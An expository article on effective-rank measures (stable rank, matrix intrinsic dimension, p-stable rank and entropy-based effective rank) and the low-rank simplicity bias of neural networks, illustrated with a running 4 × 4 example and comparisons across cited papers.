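# Effective-Rank Measures and the Low-Rank Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks

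## Singular values, rank and simplicity bias

Effective-rank measures estimate how many directions a matrix mainly acts along. Rank counts every direction equally, however weakly the matrix acts along it, while effective-rank measures discount the weak ones. Researchers apply these measures to neural networks because a network's matrices often have full rank but act mainly along a few directions. Several lines of theory and experiment connect that concentration with the older question of why networks with far more parameters than training examples predict well on unseen data. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) proposed that deeper networks tend towards solutions whose internal features occupy few directions.

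### The matrices of a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights form a matrix W, with one row for each unit of the layer and one column for each incoming number, so the weighted sums are Wx. Training adjusts the entries of every W to reduce the error on a set of examples, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest.

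A layer's outputs are called its activations, or features. For n inputs, the feature matrix Z is the n × m matrix whose rows each contain the m features of one input. Unlike a weight matrix, Z depends on the chosen inputs as well as the network. Most studies look at the penultimate layer, whose features (often called the "embedding") go into a final linear readout.

Two square matrices can be computed from the feature matrix Z. The covariance matrix is C = ZᵀZ/(n − 1), computed after subtracting the mean of each column of Z from that column. It is m × m and records how each pair of features varies together. The Gram matrix ZZᵀ is n × n and holds the inner product between the features of every pair of inputs, which is large where the network represents two inputs alike. Many authors, including Huh and colleagues, first scale each row of Z to length one, so that the entries of the Gram matrix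 are cosines.

### Singular values and a running example

A matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, which may be flattened. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, or the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions. Any matrix Z factors as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal and U and V only rotate or reflect. The singular values together are called the spectrum of the matrix. Their squares add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so dividing each square by this total gives the share of the matrix's squared size in that direction.

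The factorisation also relates the feature matrix to its covariance and Gram matrices. An eigenvalue of either matrix is the factor by which it stretches vectors along one of its principal directions. With centred features, ZᵀZ = VΣ²Vᵀ, so the i-th eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is σᵢ²/(n − 1). The non-zero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix of the same centred features are σᵢ², without the division by n − 1. This match fails if an author skips the centring or uses cosines, because the Gram matrix is then computed from a differently prepared feature matrix. Because the eigenvalues depend on squared singular values, singular values in the ratio 4 to 1 give eigenvalues in the ratio 16 to 1, and the same formula will show more concentration when applied to a covariance matrix than to the feature matrix behind it.

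The running example is a 4 × 4 matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1. The simplest such matrix has these values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Direction | Singular value | Share of the sum | Squared | Share of squared size | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 16 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 4 | 18.2% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 4.5% | 100% |

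The running example has rank 4, although one direction carries 16/22 of its squared size. By a classical theorem, the best rank-r approximation of a matrix keeps the r largest singular values and drops the rest, and its squared error is the sum of the dropped squares (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures*). For the example, the squared error is therefore 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 out of 22 at rank 1 and 2 out of 22 at rank 2.

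### Why rank fails as a measurement

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call this count ill-posed, because a tiny perturbation of the entries can change it. For example, a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 4, 2, 0 and 0 has rank 2. Adding a billionth to each of those zeros raises the rank to 4 but barely changes what the matrix does. Rounding errors and the randomness of training constantly introduce such perturbations, and Huh and colleagues found that the weight matrices they examined were nearly always of full rank. Rank can be misleading even without noise. If the singular values of a matrix halve at each step (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), its rank grows with every row and column added, yet the largest singular value always contributes at least three quarters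 of the sum of their squares.

The obvious fix is to ignore singular values below some cutoff. Matlab's default cutoff, described by Ipsen and Saibaba, is the larger dimension of the matrix times the gap between σ₁ and the next number the computer can represent. For the running example, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ in standard double precision. Such a cutoff catches rounding error, but it can't find directions that are real yet unimportant.

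A higher cutoff finds them, but nobody can justify the choice of cutoff from the matrix itself. The threshold rank in Huh and colleagues' comparison divides each singular value by the sum of them all and counts the results that reach a cutoff τ. In the running example, this rank is 4 at τ = 0.1, 2 at τ = 0.2 and 1 at τ = 0.3, and no value of τ gives 3. When Huh and colleagues tried cutoffs of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 on networks trained for linear regression, the measured rank changed drastically from one to the next. Counting the directions needed to reach a fixed share of the squared size still requires choosing that share. The example needs two directions for 90%, three for 95% and all four for 99%. Stable rank, which is a ratio, and effective rank, which is an entropy, avoid the cutoff by using the whole spectrum.

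Effective-rank measures depend on the sizes of singular values, which can be a poor guide to how much a network needs the corresponding directions. Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on three arithmetic tasks modulo 97 until they passed 97% accuracy on unseen pairs of numbers. Xu then took the change in each weight matrix of the networks' shared trunk since the start of training and kept only its largest singular directions. Keeping 50 directions per matrix preserved about 88% of the squared size of the changes, but the networks needed the missing 12%: accuracy was still at chance, roughly 1%, and began to recover only at 80 to 100 directions. Truncating all the trunk's matrices together may have compounded the damage, and the spectra were fairly flat to begin with.

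### Generalisation and simplicity bias

A network generalises when it predicts well on inputs outside its training data. An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit that data, so many different settings of the weights fit it perfectly, but only some of them generalise. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks able to memorise random labels still generalised when trained on real ones, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) recount in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. This was surprising because classical learning theory suggests that such flexible networks will generalise poorly.

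When many solutions fit equally well, gradient descent can favor some of them even though nothing in the problem specifies which to choose. This is called implicit bias. For example, infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 2. Gradient descent started from (0, 0) changes both weights by equal amounts, because the equation is symmetric in them, and converges to (1, 1), the solution closest to zero. Balzano and colleagues derive the general result for linear regression with fewer examples than weights. Every update is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent from zero ends at the solution of smallest length.

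Simplicity bias is the tendency of a network and its training to settle on simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Part of this bias may be present in the architecture before any training. Pakman and colleagues studied image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how well a random setting of the weights that fit all the training images would do on test images. Gradient training generally did better, but its advantage shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. With enough data, most settings that fit the training images seem to do reasonably well on test images too.

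One way to define simplicity is by description length. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) add the bits needed to describe a predictive rule to the bits needed to correct its errors on the training labels, and suppose that a network picks the rule with the lowest total. For example, a crude rule might take 100 bits to describe and half a bit per example to correct, while a refined rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and a tenth of a bit per example to correct. The crude rule has the lower total below 2,250 examples, and the refined rule has the lower total above that. In their tests on coloured handwritten digits, networks trained on more data switched from one kind of cue to another in the order the totals predicted. The rule with the lowest total may still be a shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them.

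### Simple weights, simple features, simple functions

Low-rank bias is the form of simplicity bias in which weights or features concentrate in few directions. The literature often conflates three claims about a trained network: that its weight matrices are approximately low-rank, that its feature matrices are approximately low-rank, and that the function it computes is simple. This does little harm in a purely linear network, because the function is a single matrix and, on sufficiently varied inputs, the rank of the features follows the rank of the weights. Balzano and colleagues point out that most of the theory concerns linear networks. This makes it easy to treat the three claims as interchangeable in nonlinear networks too, where they are not.

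Low-rank weights do not necessarily produce low-rank features, because the nonlinearity can raise the rank. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) give a small example in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*. The matrix with rows (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) has rank 1, but ReLU turns the rows into (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which gives a matrix of rank 2. They also forced the pre-activation matrix in a real network down to rank 100. After the nonlinearity, the matrix had full rank, and its first 100 singular values explained only 94% of the variance.

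Features can also be low-rank when the weights are not. For example, inputs that lie along a single line stay on a line after multiplication by any matrix, even one of full rank. *Lillama* (2024) reports that the activations of pretrained transformers are more low-rank than their weights, and relies on this difference to compress language models. The phrase "low-rank weights" is also ambiguous, because it sometimes refers to the change that training made to the weights. Balzano and colleagues note that adding a low-rank update to a full-rank matrix generally produces another full-rank matrix.

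The rank of a network's weights or features is also distinct from the simplicity of the function it computes. A network that memorises a list of coin flips could map each training input to +1 or −1 times one fixed vector. Its feature matrix on those inputs would have rank 1, though no description of what it computes would be much shorter than the list. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is about as simple as a function can be, yet all its singular values are equal. Xu's trained networks show a similar mismatch, since addition modulo 97 takes one line to state but the weight changes that implement it spread over most of the available directions.

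Huh and colleagues claim simplicity only for the embeddings and write, "We do not make any claims on the simplicity of the function." They limit the claim because an extra nonlinear layer can enlarge the set of functions a network can express while lowering the rank of its features. They therefore compare nonlinear networks that have all reached zero training error, and compute the Gram matrix on test inputs, where they expect a network that has merely memorised its training data to show a higher rank than one that has found the structure in the data. That expectation is plausible, but it is an additional assumption. Later authors tend to drop the distinction between simple embeddings and simple functions. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), for instance, defines simplicity bias as a preference for simpler hypotheses and then lists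 low-rank feature subspaces among the evidence for it.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic dimension"

In matrix analysis, the intrinsic dimension of a positive semi-definite matrix (one with no negative eigenvalues, such as a covariance or Gram matrix) is the sum of its eigenvalues, or trace, divided by the largest one. Ipsen and Saibaba use the term this way. Much of the machine-learning literature instead uses it for the number of coordinates needed locally to describe a possibly curved set of points.

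The number of coordinates needed to describe the data can be smaller or larger than the trace ratio. Points spread evenly around a circle need one coordinate, an angle, but their covariance matrix has two equal eigenvalues, so the trace ratio is 2. A long, thin cloud of points that fills four dimensions needs four coordinates, but its trace ratio may be barely above 1. Networks readily produce mismatches like the circle's. Sanyal and colleagues observe that passing data through a narrow layer guarantees that the features lie on a low-dimensional surface, but later nonlinear layers can bend this surface so that it no longer fits in any low-rank subspace.

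To avoid confusing the two, the trace ratio can be called matrix intrinsic dimension and the number of local coordinates manifold dimension. Huh and colleagues use "intrinsic dimensionality" for a third quantity, the rank of the linear map that their regression networks had to learn. Their other term for it, "task rank", is clearer.

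## Stable rank, matrix intrinsic dimension and the p-stable rank

### Stable rank

The stable rank of a non-zero matrix A is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value:

sr(A) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The running example has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, so its stable rank is 22/16 = 1.375. Each direction adds the square of its singular value divided by the square of the largest one, so the strongest direction adds 1, the next adds (2/4)² = 1/4, and the last two add 1/16 each. The strongest direction accounts for 16/22 = 72.7% of the sum of squared singular values, and the stable rank is the reciprocal of this share.

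Each of these terms lies between 0 and 1, and the first is 1, so stable rank lies between 1 and the rank. It equals the rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. For n singular values that halve at each step, the stable rank is (4/3)(1 − 4⁻ⁿ), which is below 4/3 for every n. (Ipsen and Saibaba's preprint has 1/n in place of 4⁻ⁿ, which would give a 1 × 1 matrix a stable rank of zero.) Rotating a matrix or multiplying it by a non-zero number does not change its stable rank.

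Rudelson and Vershynin (2007), in *Sampling from large matrices*, introduced this ratio under the name "numerical rank". They wanted to find the main directions of a matrix too big for a computer's working memory from only a few of its rows. Their method draws rows at random with probability proportional to squared length, computes the top k singular directions of this sample, and projects the full matrix onto them. The error, measured by its largest singular value, exceeds the best possible rank-k error by at most a chosen fraction of σ₁. For a fixed fraction and failure probability, the number of rows needed does not depend on the size of the matrix. It grows like r log r, where r is the stable rank, compared with r² in the best earlier result.

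The ratio itself is older and appears in a theorem that Bourgain and Tzafriri published in 1987, which Naor and Youssef (2016) recount in *Restricted invertibility revisited*. The theorem concerns m × m matrices whose columns all have length one. Any such matrix contains a set of columns that are far from linearly dependent, and the size of the set is at least a constant times m/σ₁². The squared entries of the matrix add up to m, so m/σ₁² is its stable rank.

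A matrix with two columns shows how stable rank relates to linear dependence. If both columns have length one and the angle between them is θ, the squared singular values are 1 + |cos θ| and 1 − |cos θ|, so the stable rank is 2/(1 + |cos θ|). This is 2 at a right angle, 4/3 at 60 degrees and 1 when the columns are parallel. More generally, *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard* (2025) proves that k independent columns of length one have a stable rank of at most k, and reach k only if they are orthogonal.

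For a weight matrix, stable rank also limits how well a layer can separate signal from noise. Suppose the input x to a layer W has length one, and add independent random noise of variance 1 to each of its coordinates. The noise in the output has an expected squared length equal to the sum of the squared singular values, which is 22 in the running example. The signal Wx has a squared length of at most σ₁² = 16. The ratio of noise to signal is therefore at least the stable rank of W, and equals it when x lies along the direction that W stretches most. Ipsen and Saibaba cite this inequality as one reason stable rank appears in the theory of deep networks.

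### Matrix intrinsic dimension

Matrix intrinsic dimension, the trace ratio for positive semi-definite matrices such as covariance and Gram matrices, uses the eigenvalues without squaring them:

intdim(A) = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / λ₁

Tropp (2015), in *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, uses the matrix intrinsic dimension to bound the largest eigenvalue of a sum of random matrices. The standard bounds contain the logarithm of the matrix's size. Tropp replaces that size with twice the matrix intrinsic dimension, so for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a matrix intrinsic dimension of 10, the logarithm falls from log 4,096 ≈ 8.3 to log 20 ≈ 3.0. The ratio is still used in statistics, where *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) derives confidence intervals for it.

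Like stable rank, matrix intrinsic dimension lies between 1 and the rank. It equals the rank whenever all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. Tropp's text says this happens only for multiples of the identity, but the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0 is a counterexample. Tropp also warns that a larger matrix can have a smaller matrix intrinsic dimension. For example, raising one eigenvalue of the 3 × 3 identity from 1 to 100 stretches no direction less than before, but it lowers the matrix intrinsic dimension from 3 to 1.02.

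The link with stable rank is that the eigenvalues of AᵀA are the squared singular values of A. Its trace is their sum and its largest eigenvalue is σ₁², so

intdim(AᵀA) = sr(A).

The same holds for AAᵀ. The factor 1/(n − 1) in the covariance matrix cancels in the ratio, so its matrix intrinsic dimension equals the stable rank of the centred features. It therefore matters whether a spectrum belongs to the covariance matrix or to the features. If 4, 2, 1 and 1 are the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, its matrix intrinsic dimension is 8/4 = 2. If they are the singular values of the centred features, the covariance matrix has eigenvalues proportional to 16, 4, 1 and 1, and its matrix intrinsic dimension is 22/16 = 1.375.

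### Schatten norms and the p-stable rank

Stable rank adds up squares and matrix intrinsic dimension adds up first powers. Ipsen and Saibaba put both into one family with the help of the Schatten p-norm, which treats the singular values as a list and takes the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers:

‖A‖ₚ = (σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + σ₃ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the nuclear norm, the plain sum of the singular values. With p = 2 it is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. As p grows without limit it approaches the largest singular value, known as the spectral or operator norm. Schatten norms never increase with p: for the running example they are 8 at p = 1, 4.69 at p = 2, 4.07 at p = 4 and 4 in the limit. (Ipsen and Saibaba's preprint states this ordering backwards, though their later results rely on the correct one.)

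The p-stable rank is the p-th power of the ratio between the Schatten p-norm and the spectral norm:

srₚ(A) = ‖A‖ₚᵖ / σ₁ᵖ = 1 + (σ₂/σ₁)ᵖ + (σ₃/σ₁)ᵖ + …

Setting p = 2 gives stable rank. Setting p = 1 gives matrix intrinsic dimension if the matrix is positive semi-definite, because its singular values then equal its eigenvalues. For any other matrix, sr₁ is still defined as the nuclear norm divided by the spectral norm.

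srₚ never increases as p rises, because raising a ratio below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. At p = 0, every non-zero singular value contributes 1, so srₚ equals the rank.

| p | Sum of p-th powers | σ₁ᵖ | srₚ of the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 22 | 16 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 274 | 256 | 1.070 |
| 8 | 65,794 | 65,536 | 1.004 |

As p grows, srₚ falls towards 1 only if the largest singular value is unique. If several singular values tie for the largest, each contributes 1 at every finite p, so srₚ falls only towards the number of tied values. All singular values of the identity matrix are equal, so its p-stable rank equals its rank for every finite p.

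Moving from a matrix to its covariance or Gram matrix squares every singular value, which has the same effect as doubling p:

srₚ(AᵀA) = 1 + (σ₂²/σ₁²)ᵖ + … = sr₂ₚ(A)

At p = 1, the identity srₚ(AᵀA) = sr₂ₚ(A) says that the matrix intrinsic dimension of AᵀA equals the stable rank of A. At p = 2, it gives sr(AᵀA) = sr₄(A), which is smaller than sr(A) unless all the non-zero singular values of A are equal. The ranks of A and AᵀA, by contrast, are always equal.

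### The rank laws that stable rank breaks

Reasoning about rank often relies on four laws. Deleting a column can't raise a matrix's rank. The rank of a sum can't exceed the sum of the ranks, and the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor. Multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the rank. Ipsen and Saibaba show that all four laws can fail for stable rank, and diagonal matrices suffice as counterexamples. In the table, diag(10, 1) is the matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

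| Operation | Stable rank before | Stable rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the first column of diag(10, 1, 1, 1) | 1.03 | 3 |
| Add diag(10, 2, 2, 2) and diag(−10, −1, −1, −1) | 1.12 and 1.03 | 3 |
| Multiply diag(10, 1) by diag(1, 10) | 1.01 and 1.01 | 2 |
| Multiply diag(4, 2, 1, 1) by the invertible diag(1/4, 1/2, 1, 1) | 1.375 | 4 |

The failures all come from dividing by σ₁². Removing the strongest direction, or raising the others to its level, makes all the other directions contribute more to the ratio.

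A single unit with very large activations can keep a feature matrix's stable rank near 1. Removing that unit's column can raise the stable rank severalfold, even though it leaves the network with fewer features. Comparisons of stable rank before and after pruning need to account for this.

Because the sum law fails for stable rank, one can infer little about the stable rank of a training update from the stable ranks of the weights before and after it. Suppose a weight matrix starts as diag(10, 1, 1, 1) and ends as diag(10, 2, 2, 2). Its stable rank is close to 1 at both times, but the change is diag(0, 1, 1, 1), which has a stable rank of 3. Ipsen and Saibaba mention another consequence, which concerns generalisation bounds. Some of these bounds contain the sum of the stable ranks of a network's layers, and if the sum law held, the stable rank of the summed weight matrices would be a lower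 bound on that total.

Low stable rank in every layer of a linear network does not guarantee low stable rank in the whole map, which is the product of the layers' weight matrices. For example, diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10) each have stable rank 1.01, but their product multiplies every input by 10 and has stable rank 2, the maximum for a 2 × 2 matrix. Exact rank differs in that a single low-rank layer limits the rank of the whole map.

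Multiplying a weight matrix by an invertible matrix can change its stable rank, and this is the most troublesome case for neural networks because the network may still compute the same function. ReLU satisfies ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c, so dividing a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c and multiplying its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If the first layer's weight matrix is diag(4, 2, 1, 1), rescaling the first two units in this way, by 4 and 2, turns it into the identity and raises its stable rank from 1.375 to 4. Dividing the four units' incoming weights by 4, 20, 10 and 10 instead gives diag(1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and lowers the stable rank to 1.03. The stable rank of a weight matrix therefore depends partly on how training happened to scale the units, and it can differ greatly between networks that compute the same function.

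Ipsen and Saibaba find, however, that multiplying by an invertible matrix can change srₚ by a factor of at most κᵖ in either direction, where κ is the invertible matrix's condition number, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A multiplier with κ = 1.1 can change the stable rank by at most 21%, and a rotation, with κ = 1, can't change it at all. In the last row of the table, κ is 4, which permits a factor of 16, so the limit is too loose to be useful there.

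### The sum law for matrix intrinsic dimension

Matrix intrinsic dimension also fails the laws for deletion, products and invertible multiplication. Deleting the first row and column of diag(10, 1, 1, 1) raises it from 1.3 to 3, for example. But it does obey the sum law. If A and B are positive semi-definite, then

intdim(A + B) ≤ intdim(A) + intdim(B).

The proof takes a few lines. Traces add, so the trace of A + B is the trace of A plus the trace of B. For any vector u of length one, uᵀ(A + B)u = uᵀAu + uᵀBu, and neither term on the right is negative. The largest eigenvalue of a positive semi-definite matrix is the largest value that such an expression can take, so the largest eigenvalue of A + B is at least as large as that of A and at least as large as that of B. Dividing the two traces by this larger number gives at most intdim(A) and intdim(B) respectively. (If either matrix is zero,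 the law holds trivially.)

Stable rank is not subadditive, even for positive semi-definite matrices. The matrices diag(2, 0, 1, 1) and diag(0, 2, 1, 1) each have a stable rank of 6/4 = 1.5, but their sum, diag(2, 2, 2, 2), has a stable rank of 4. Their matrix intrinsic dimensions are 2 each, which add up to exactly 4, the intrinsic dimension of the sum. Ipsen and Saibaba prove a weaker law for positive semi-definite matrices: the square root of the stable rank of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots of the stable ranks. In this example, 2 ≤ 1.22 + 1.22. The same law holds for the p-th root of srₚ for every p ≥ 1.

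If Z₁ holds the features of one set of inputs and Z₂ those of another, stacking them gives a matrix Z with ZᵀZ = Z₁ᵀZ₁ + Z₂ᵀZ₂. Since sr(Z) = intdim(ZᵀZ), the sum law implies that the stable rank of the combined features is at most the sum of the two sets' stable ranks. Centring the combined features adds a rank-one matrix, which comes from the difference between the two sets' means and raises the bound by at most 1.

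Adding a single input can therefore raise the stable rank of uncentred features by at most 1, but there is no similar limit on how far it can lower it. For example, if ZᵀZ is diag(0, 1, 1, 1), the stable rank is 3. Adding an input with features (10, 0, 0, 0) changes ZᵀZ to diag(100, 1, 1, 1) and lowers the stable rank to 1.03, even though the features of the other inputs span three directions.

### How stable is stable rank?

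Rudelson and Vershynin proposed their ratio as a replacement for rank that changes little under small perturbations, and Ipsen and Saibaba quantify the change. Their result concerns the p-th root of srₚ, which is the ratio of norms ‖A‖ₚ/σ₁.

Suppose that A changes to A + E, where E has rank r and its largest singular value is ε times that of A, with ε below 1. By the triangle inequality, the denominator of the ratio changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The numerator changes by at most ‖E‖ₚ. Since E has r non-zero singular values, none larger than εσ₁, its Schatten p-norm is at most r^(1/p)·εσ₁. Putting these together gives

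(srₚ(A)^(1/p) − r^(1/p)·ε) / (1 + ε) ≤ srₚ(A + E)^(1/p) ≤ (srₚ(A)^(1/p) + r^(1/p)·ε) / (1 − ε).

In the running example, with p = 2 and a full-rank perturbation with ε = 0.01, the square root of the stable rank starts at 1.173 and must end between 1.141 and 1.205. The stable rank therefore stays between about 1.30 and 1.45. The bounds are tighter if A and E are both positive semi-definite, because the perturbation cannot then reduce either norm.

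The factor r^(1/p) matters little for a 4 × 4 matrix, but it can be large for the matrices in a modern network. If a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a single non-zero singular value of 1, and noise raises the other 4,095 singular values to 0.01, the rank rises from 1 to 4,096. The stable rank rises only to 1.41, and sr₄ stays close to 1. But sr₁ rises to about 42, because it adds the 4,095 contributions of 0.01 without squaring them. "Stable" therefore means that a small enough perturbation has a small effect, and how small it must be depends on p and on the size of the matrix. A higher p reduces the influence of a long tail of small singular values, but also that of moderately large ones.

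### One name, several formulas

Two papers from 2026 report the "stable rank" of a network's features but compute different quantities. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, apply the formula to the feature matrix. They point out that for centred features the result equals the published measure NE Sum, which divides the sum of the covariance eigenvalues by the largest one. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-I*, apply the formula to the covariance matrix, and so divide the sum of the squared eigenvalues by the largest squared eigenvalue. In terms of the centred features, the first quantity is sr₂ and the second is sr₄.

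The two values are 1.375 and 1.07 in the running example, but they can differ much more. Kapil and Upla studied a small vision transformer with 384 features per token. If the covariance matrix of such features had one eigenvalue of 10 and 383 eigenvalues of 1, the stable rank of the features would be 393/10 = 39.3 and that of the covariance matrix would be 483/100 = 4.83. A reader who compared these numbers without checking the formulas might conclude that one network used about eight times as many directions as another, when both numbers describe the same data.

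Converting exactly between the two versions requires the full spectrum. Given only sr₄ and the rank, sr₂ is at least sr₄ and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at most the square root of the product of the rank and sr₄. In the 384-dimensional example, an sr₄ of 4.83 means only that sr₂ is between 4.83 and 43. The two versions can even order networks differently. Covariance eigenvalues of 4, 2, 2, 2 and 2 give an sr₂ of 3 and an sr₄ of 2, while eigenvalues of 4, 4, 1, 1 and 0 give 2.5 and 2.125. Features with the first set of eigenvalues therefore have the higher stable rank by Arputharaj and colleagues' formula but the lower one by Kapil and Upla's.

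Kapil and Upla also report what they call spectral anisotropy, the largest covariance eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is the reciprocal of sr₂. It fell in most layers as their network trained, so the ordinary stable rank of those layers' features rose. In the network's final summary features, both versions rose.

"Stable rank" has other meanings in older mathematics. Naor and Youssef note that some authors use it for the nuclear norm divided by the spectral norm, which is sr₁. They also define a "p-stable rank", for p > 2, as (‖A‖₂/‖A‖ₚ)^(2p/(p − 2)). At p = 4 this equals (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴, where σᵢ are the singular values of A. For centred features, it is the participation ratio of the covariance. Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava (2017), in *Interlacing Families III*, call the same quantity the "Schatten 4-norm stable rank". In the deep-learning literature, *When do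 spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) uses "effective rank" for the trace of a positive semi-definite matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue, although the name more often refers to a measure based on entropy.

| Name in the source | Source | Formula in the singular values of A | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank of A | Rudelson and Vershynin | sum of σᵢ², over σ₁² | 1.375 |
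| Stable rank of A | Arputharaj and colleagues | sum of σᵢ², over σ₁² | 1.375 |
| Effective rank of AᵀA | *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* | sum of σᵢ², over σ₁² | 1.375 |
| Stable rank of the covariance | Kapil and Upla | sum of σᵢ⁴, over σ₁⁴ | 1.07 |
| p-stable rank of A, p = 4 | Ipsen and Saibaba | sum of σᵢ⁴, over σ₁⁴ | 1.07 |
| p-stable rank of A, p = 4 | Naor and Youssef | squared sum of σᵢ², over sum of σᵢ⁴ | 1.77 |

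As p grows, Ipsen and Saibaba's p-stable rank falls towards 1 when the largest singular value is unique, while Naor and Youssef's falls only as far as the ordinary stable rank. As p falls towards 2, Naor and Youssef's measure approaches the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values, rescaled to sum to one. The participation ratio and stable rank differ most when one singular value stands out above many roughly equal ones. Naor and Youssef give an example that, for a matrix with 10,000 singular values, has one equal to 10 and 9,999 equal to 1. Its stable rank is about 101, but its participation ratio is about 5,100. The participation ratio better indicates how many nearly independent columns such a matrix contains. When the columns have equal lengths, theorems can guarantee a number that grows in proportion to the matrix's size, whereas the guarantee based on stable rank grows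 only with the square root of the size.

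## Spectral entropy and effective rank

Stable rank depends only on the strongest direction's share of the total, so it cannot distinguish spectra that have the same share but differ in their remaining eigenvalues. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) compares four-variable correlation matrices with a largest eigenvalue of 2. With eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, the sum divided by the largest is 4/2 = 2. With eigenvalues 2, 1, 1 and 0, the ratio is still 2, although the data vary in three directions instead of two. An entropy-based measure gives 2 for the first matrix and 2.83 for the second.

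### Entropy and its exponential

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, treat the spectrum of a matrix as a probability distribution. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives weights pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) that add up to one. The spectral entropy is the Shannon entropy of these weights,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where log is the natural logarithm and 0 log 0 counts as 0. The effective rank is the exponential of this entropy, e^H.

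The running example has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, so its weights pᵢ are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. In base 2, the values of −log pᵢ are 1, 2, 3 and 3. The entropy is their weighted average, 1.75 bits, so the effective rank is 2^1.75 ≈ 3.36. With natural logarithms the entropy is about 1.21, and raising e to that power gives the same effective rank.

The exponential turns the entropy into a count. If k directions have equal weights of 1/k, the entropy is log k and its exponential is k. An effective rank of 3.36 therefore means that the spectrum has the same entropy as 3.36 equally weighted directions would have, if fractions of a direction were possible. The effective rank also doubles, as a count should, when two copies of a matrix are placed in separate diagonal blocks of a larger one, because this halves every weight and adds log 2 to the entropy. Del Giudice points out that ecologists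 have long used the same calculation to turn the shares of species in a community into an "effective number of species".

The effective dimension does not describe the shape of the data. One of Del Giudice's illustrations is a three-dimensional ellipsoid, narrowed along two of its axes, that has an effective dimension of exactly 2 but looks nothing like a flat disc.

Roy and Vetterli give the exponential a more concrete meaning with a theorem that L. L. Campbell published in 1960. The theorem concerns R independent copies of a random vector whose variance along the i-th direction is σᵢ, and all the products formed by taking one coordinate from each copy. With M directions, an exact description of these products needs M^R coefficients, one for each way of choosing a direction from every copy. Campbell showed that K of them are enough to make the relative error vanish as R grows, where the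 R-th root of K approaches the effective rank. In the running example, roughly 2^(1.75R) of the 4^R = 2^(2R) coefficients are needed, which is about one in 34 million for 100 copies.

The weights in Campbell's theorem are variances. The variances of a network's centred features are proportional to the squared singular values of the feature matrix, so the theorem supports computing the entropy from the squared values, not the unsquared ones. Many neural network papers nevertheless cite Roy and Vetterli and use the unsquared values.

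Roy and Vetterli wanted a smooth substitute for rank in signal processing, where a common task is to find the parameter that makes a matrix lose rank. Gradient methods can't minimise an integer, so the usual approach was to minimise the smallest singular value instead. They compared this with minimising the effective rank in a single small example, locating diffusing sources from a few measurements with a 3 × 3 matrix. Both methods found the right parameter when there was no noise. With a little noise, the smallest singular value gave almost no indication of the right parameter, while the effective rank still had a clear minimum.

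### Which rank laws survive

Effective rank lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank only when all non-zero singular values are equal. Rotating, transposing or rescaling a matrix leaves it unchanged. Roy and Vetterli illustrate how it differs from rank with four variables arranged in a ring, where neighbours have correlation ρ and opposite variables have correlation ρ². The rank of the correlation matrix is 4 for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but the effective rank falls from 4 at ρ = 0 to 3.08 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.49 at ρ = 0.9.

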